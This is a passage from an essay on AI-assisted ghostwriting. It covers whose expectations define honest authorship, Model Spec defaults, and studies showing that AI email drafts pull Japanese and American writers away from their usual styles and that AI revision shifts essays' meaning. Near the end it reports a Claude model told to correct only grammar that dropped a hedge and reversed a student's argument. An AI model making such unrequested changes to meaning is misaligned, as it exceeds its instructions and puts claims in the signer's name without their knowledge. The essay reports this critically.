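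Defenders of local norms can object that considering "a reader who relies on authorship" may impose one culture's expectations on everyone. The families who received letters from Mexico City's public letter-writers often knew that the sender hadn't written them. A stranger who expects people to write their own personal letters might feel misled, but the letter wasn't meant for that stranger. If every possible reader's expectations counted, everyone would have to meet the strictest reader's standard.

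Both objections are sound, and together they suggest judging ghostwriting by what the intended readers expect. The two views agree by that standard about speeches, most opinion columns and graded coursework. They still disagree when writers share a custom that their intended readers don't know about, such as students drafting their own recommendation letters without the admissions committee's knowledge. The committee's expectations should outweigh the professor's approval, because the letter exists to inform the committee. If the committee has said it accepts student drafts, this objection disappears.

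The Model Spec doesn't fully adopt either view. By default, OpenAI's models shouldn't mislead users, businesses or third parties, who could include the reader of a letter. But an explicit instruction can override that default, and the Model Spec doesn't make clear whether the default covers a draft that someone else will sign.

### Help that changes the writer's style

A model can respect a community's rule about who may write a text and still replace the community's way of writing. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Japanese and 89 American workers to each write three emails to a supervisor in their own language, asking a favor, disagreeing or turning down a task. Each worker wrote one email without AI, one with a direct AI draft available and one with an indirect, apologetic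 AI draft available. The researchers counted apologies, hedges and other marks of an indirect style per 100 words.

Without AI, the Japanese emails were more indirect than the American ones. The drafts pulled both groups away from their usual style:

| Group | Change with a direct draft | Change with an indirect draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese workers | 3.70 fewer marks | 0.23 |
| American workers | 0.53 | 4.90 more marks |

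Sakai and colleagues conclude that a draft influences writers more when it clashes with their culture. Much of this effect may arise simply because writers kept most of the draft. On average, more than 85% of the words in the finished emails came from it, so the emails ended up close to its style, and the writers who started furthest from that style moved the most. The experiment shows that people mostly leave a foreign style in, not that they are especially drawn to it.

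The researchers also chose the drafts with the greatest contrast in style, so everyday drafts should have smaller effects. The models wrote more indirect drafts when prompted in Japanese than in English, so a Japanese worker would often get a more suitable draft than the direct one in the experiment. Some people also avoid the problem by not using the draft. Only 64% of the Americans opened both drafts, compared with 97% of the Japanese, and the analysis left out everyone who didn't open both.

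Sakai and colleagues also cite an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which a model suggested how to continue people's sentences. Indian writers accepted 25% of the suggestions and Americans 19%, and the Indian writers' text moved toward American patterns. That change in the writing is better evidence of cultural pressure than the gap in acceptance, which might only show that suggestions save more effort for people writing in a second language. An Indian manager might be entitled to AI help with a letter and still send one that sounds American to the people who know her.

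AI help can change what a text means as well as how it sounds. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 100 Americans wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use a model. Heavy use was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. Heavy users were also more likely to say that their essay was less creative and not in their own voice. The researchers assigned access to the model at random, but participants chose how much to use it. People without a strong opinion may have used it more, in which case the model didn't cause all of the neutrality.

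The second part of the study avoids this problem. The researchers took 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT came out, and had three models revise them. Even when told to correct only the grammar, the models changed the meaning significantly. The models also received an expert's comments on each essay, which may have prompted some of the changes, but one grammar edit by a Claude model is hard to excuse. The student had written that America is perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because the benefits don't outweigh the drawbacks. The model dropped the "perhaps" and changed the reason to say that the drawbacks don't outweigh the benefits, which is an argument for the other side.

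Universities and journals commonly treat grammar correction as harmless, and many don't ask authors to disclose it. A student could follow such a rule exactly and still hand in a claim they never made. A model that edits a text for someone else to sign should therefore change as little as it can and mark every change, so that the signer can reject any that alter the meaning. It also helps to ask who will read the text, because the model can use the answer to decide which authorship rule applies and how many apologies to leave in.
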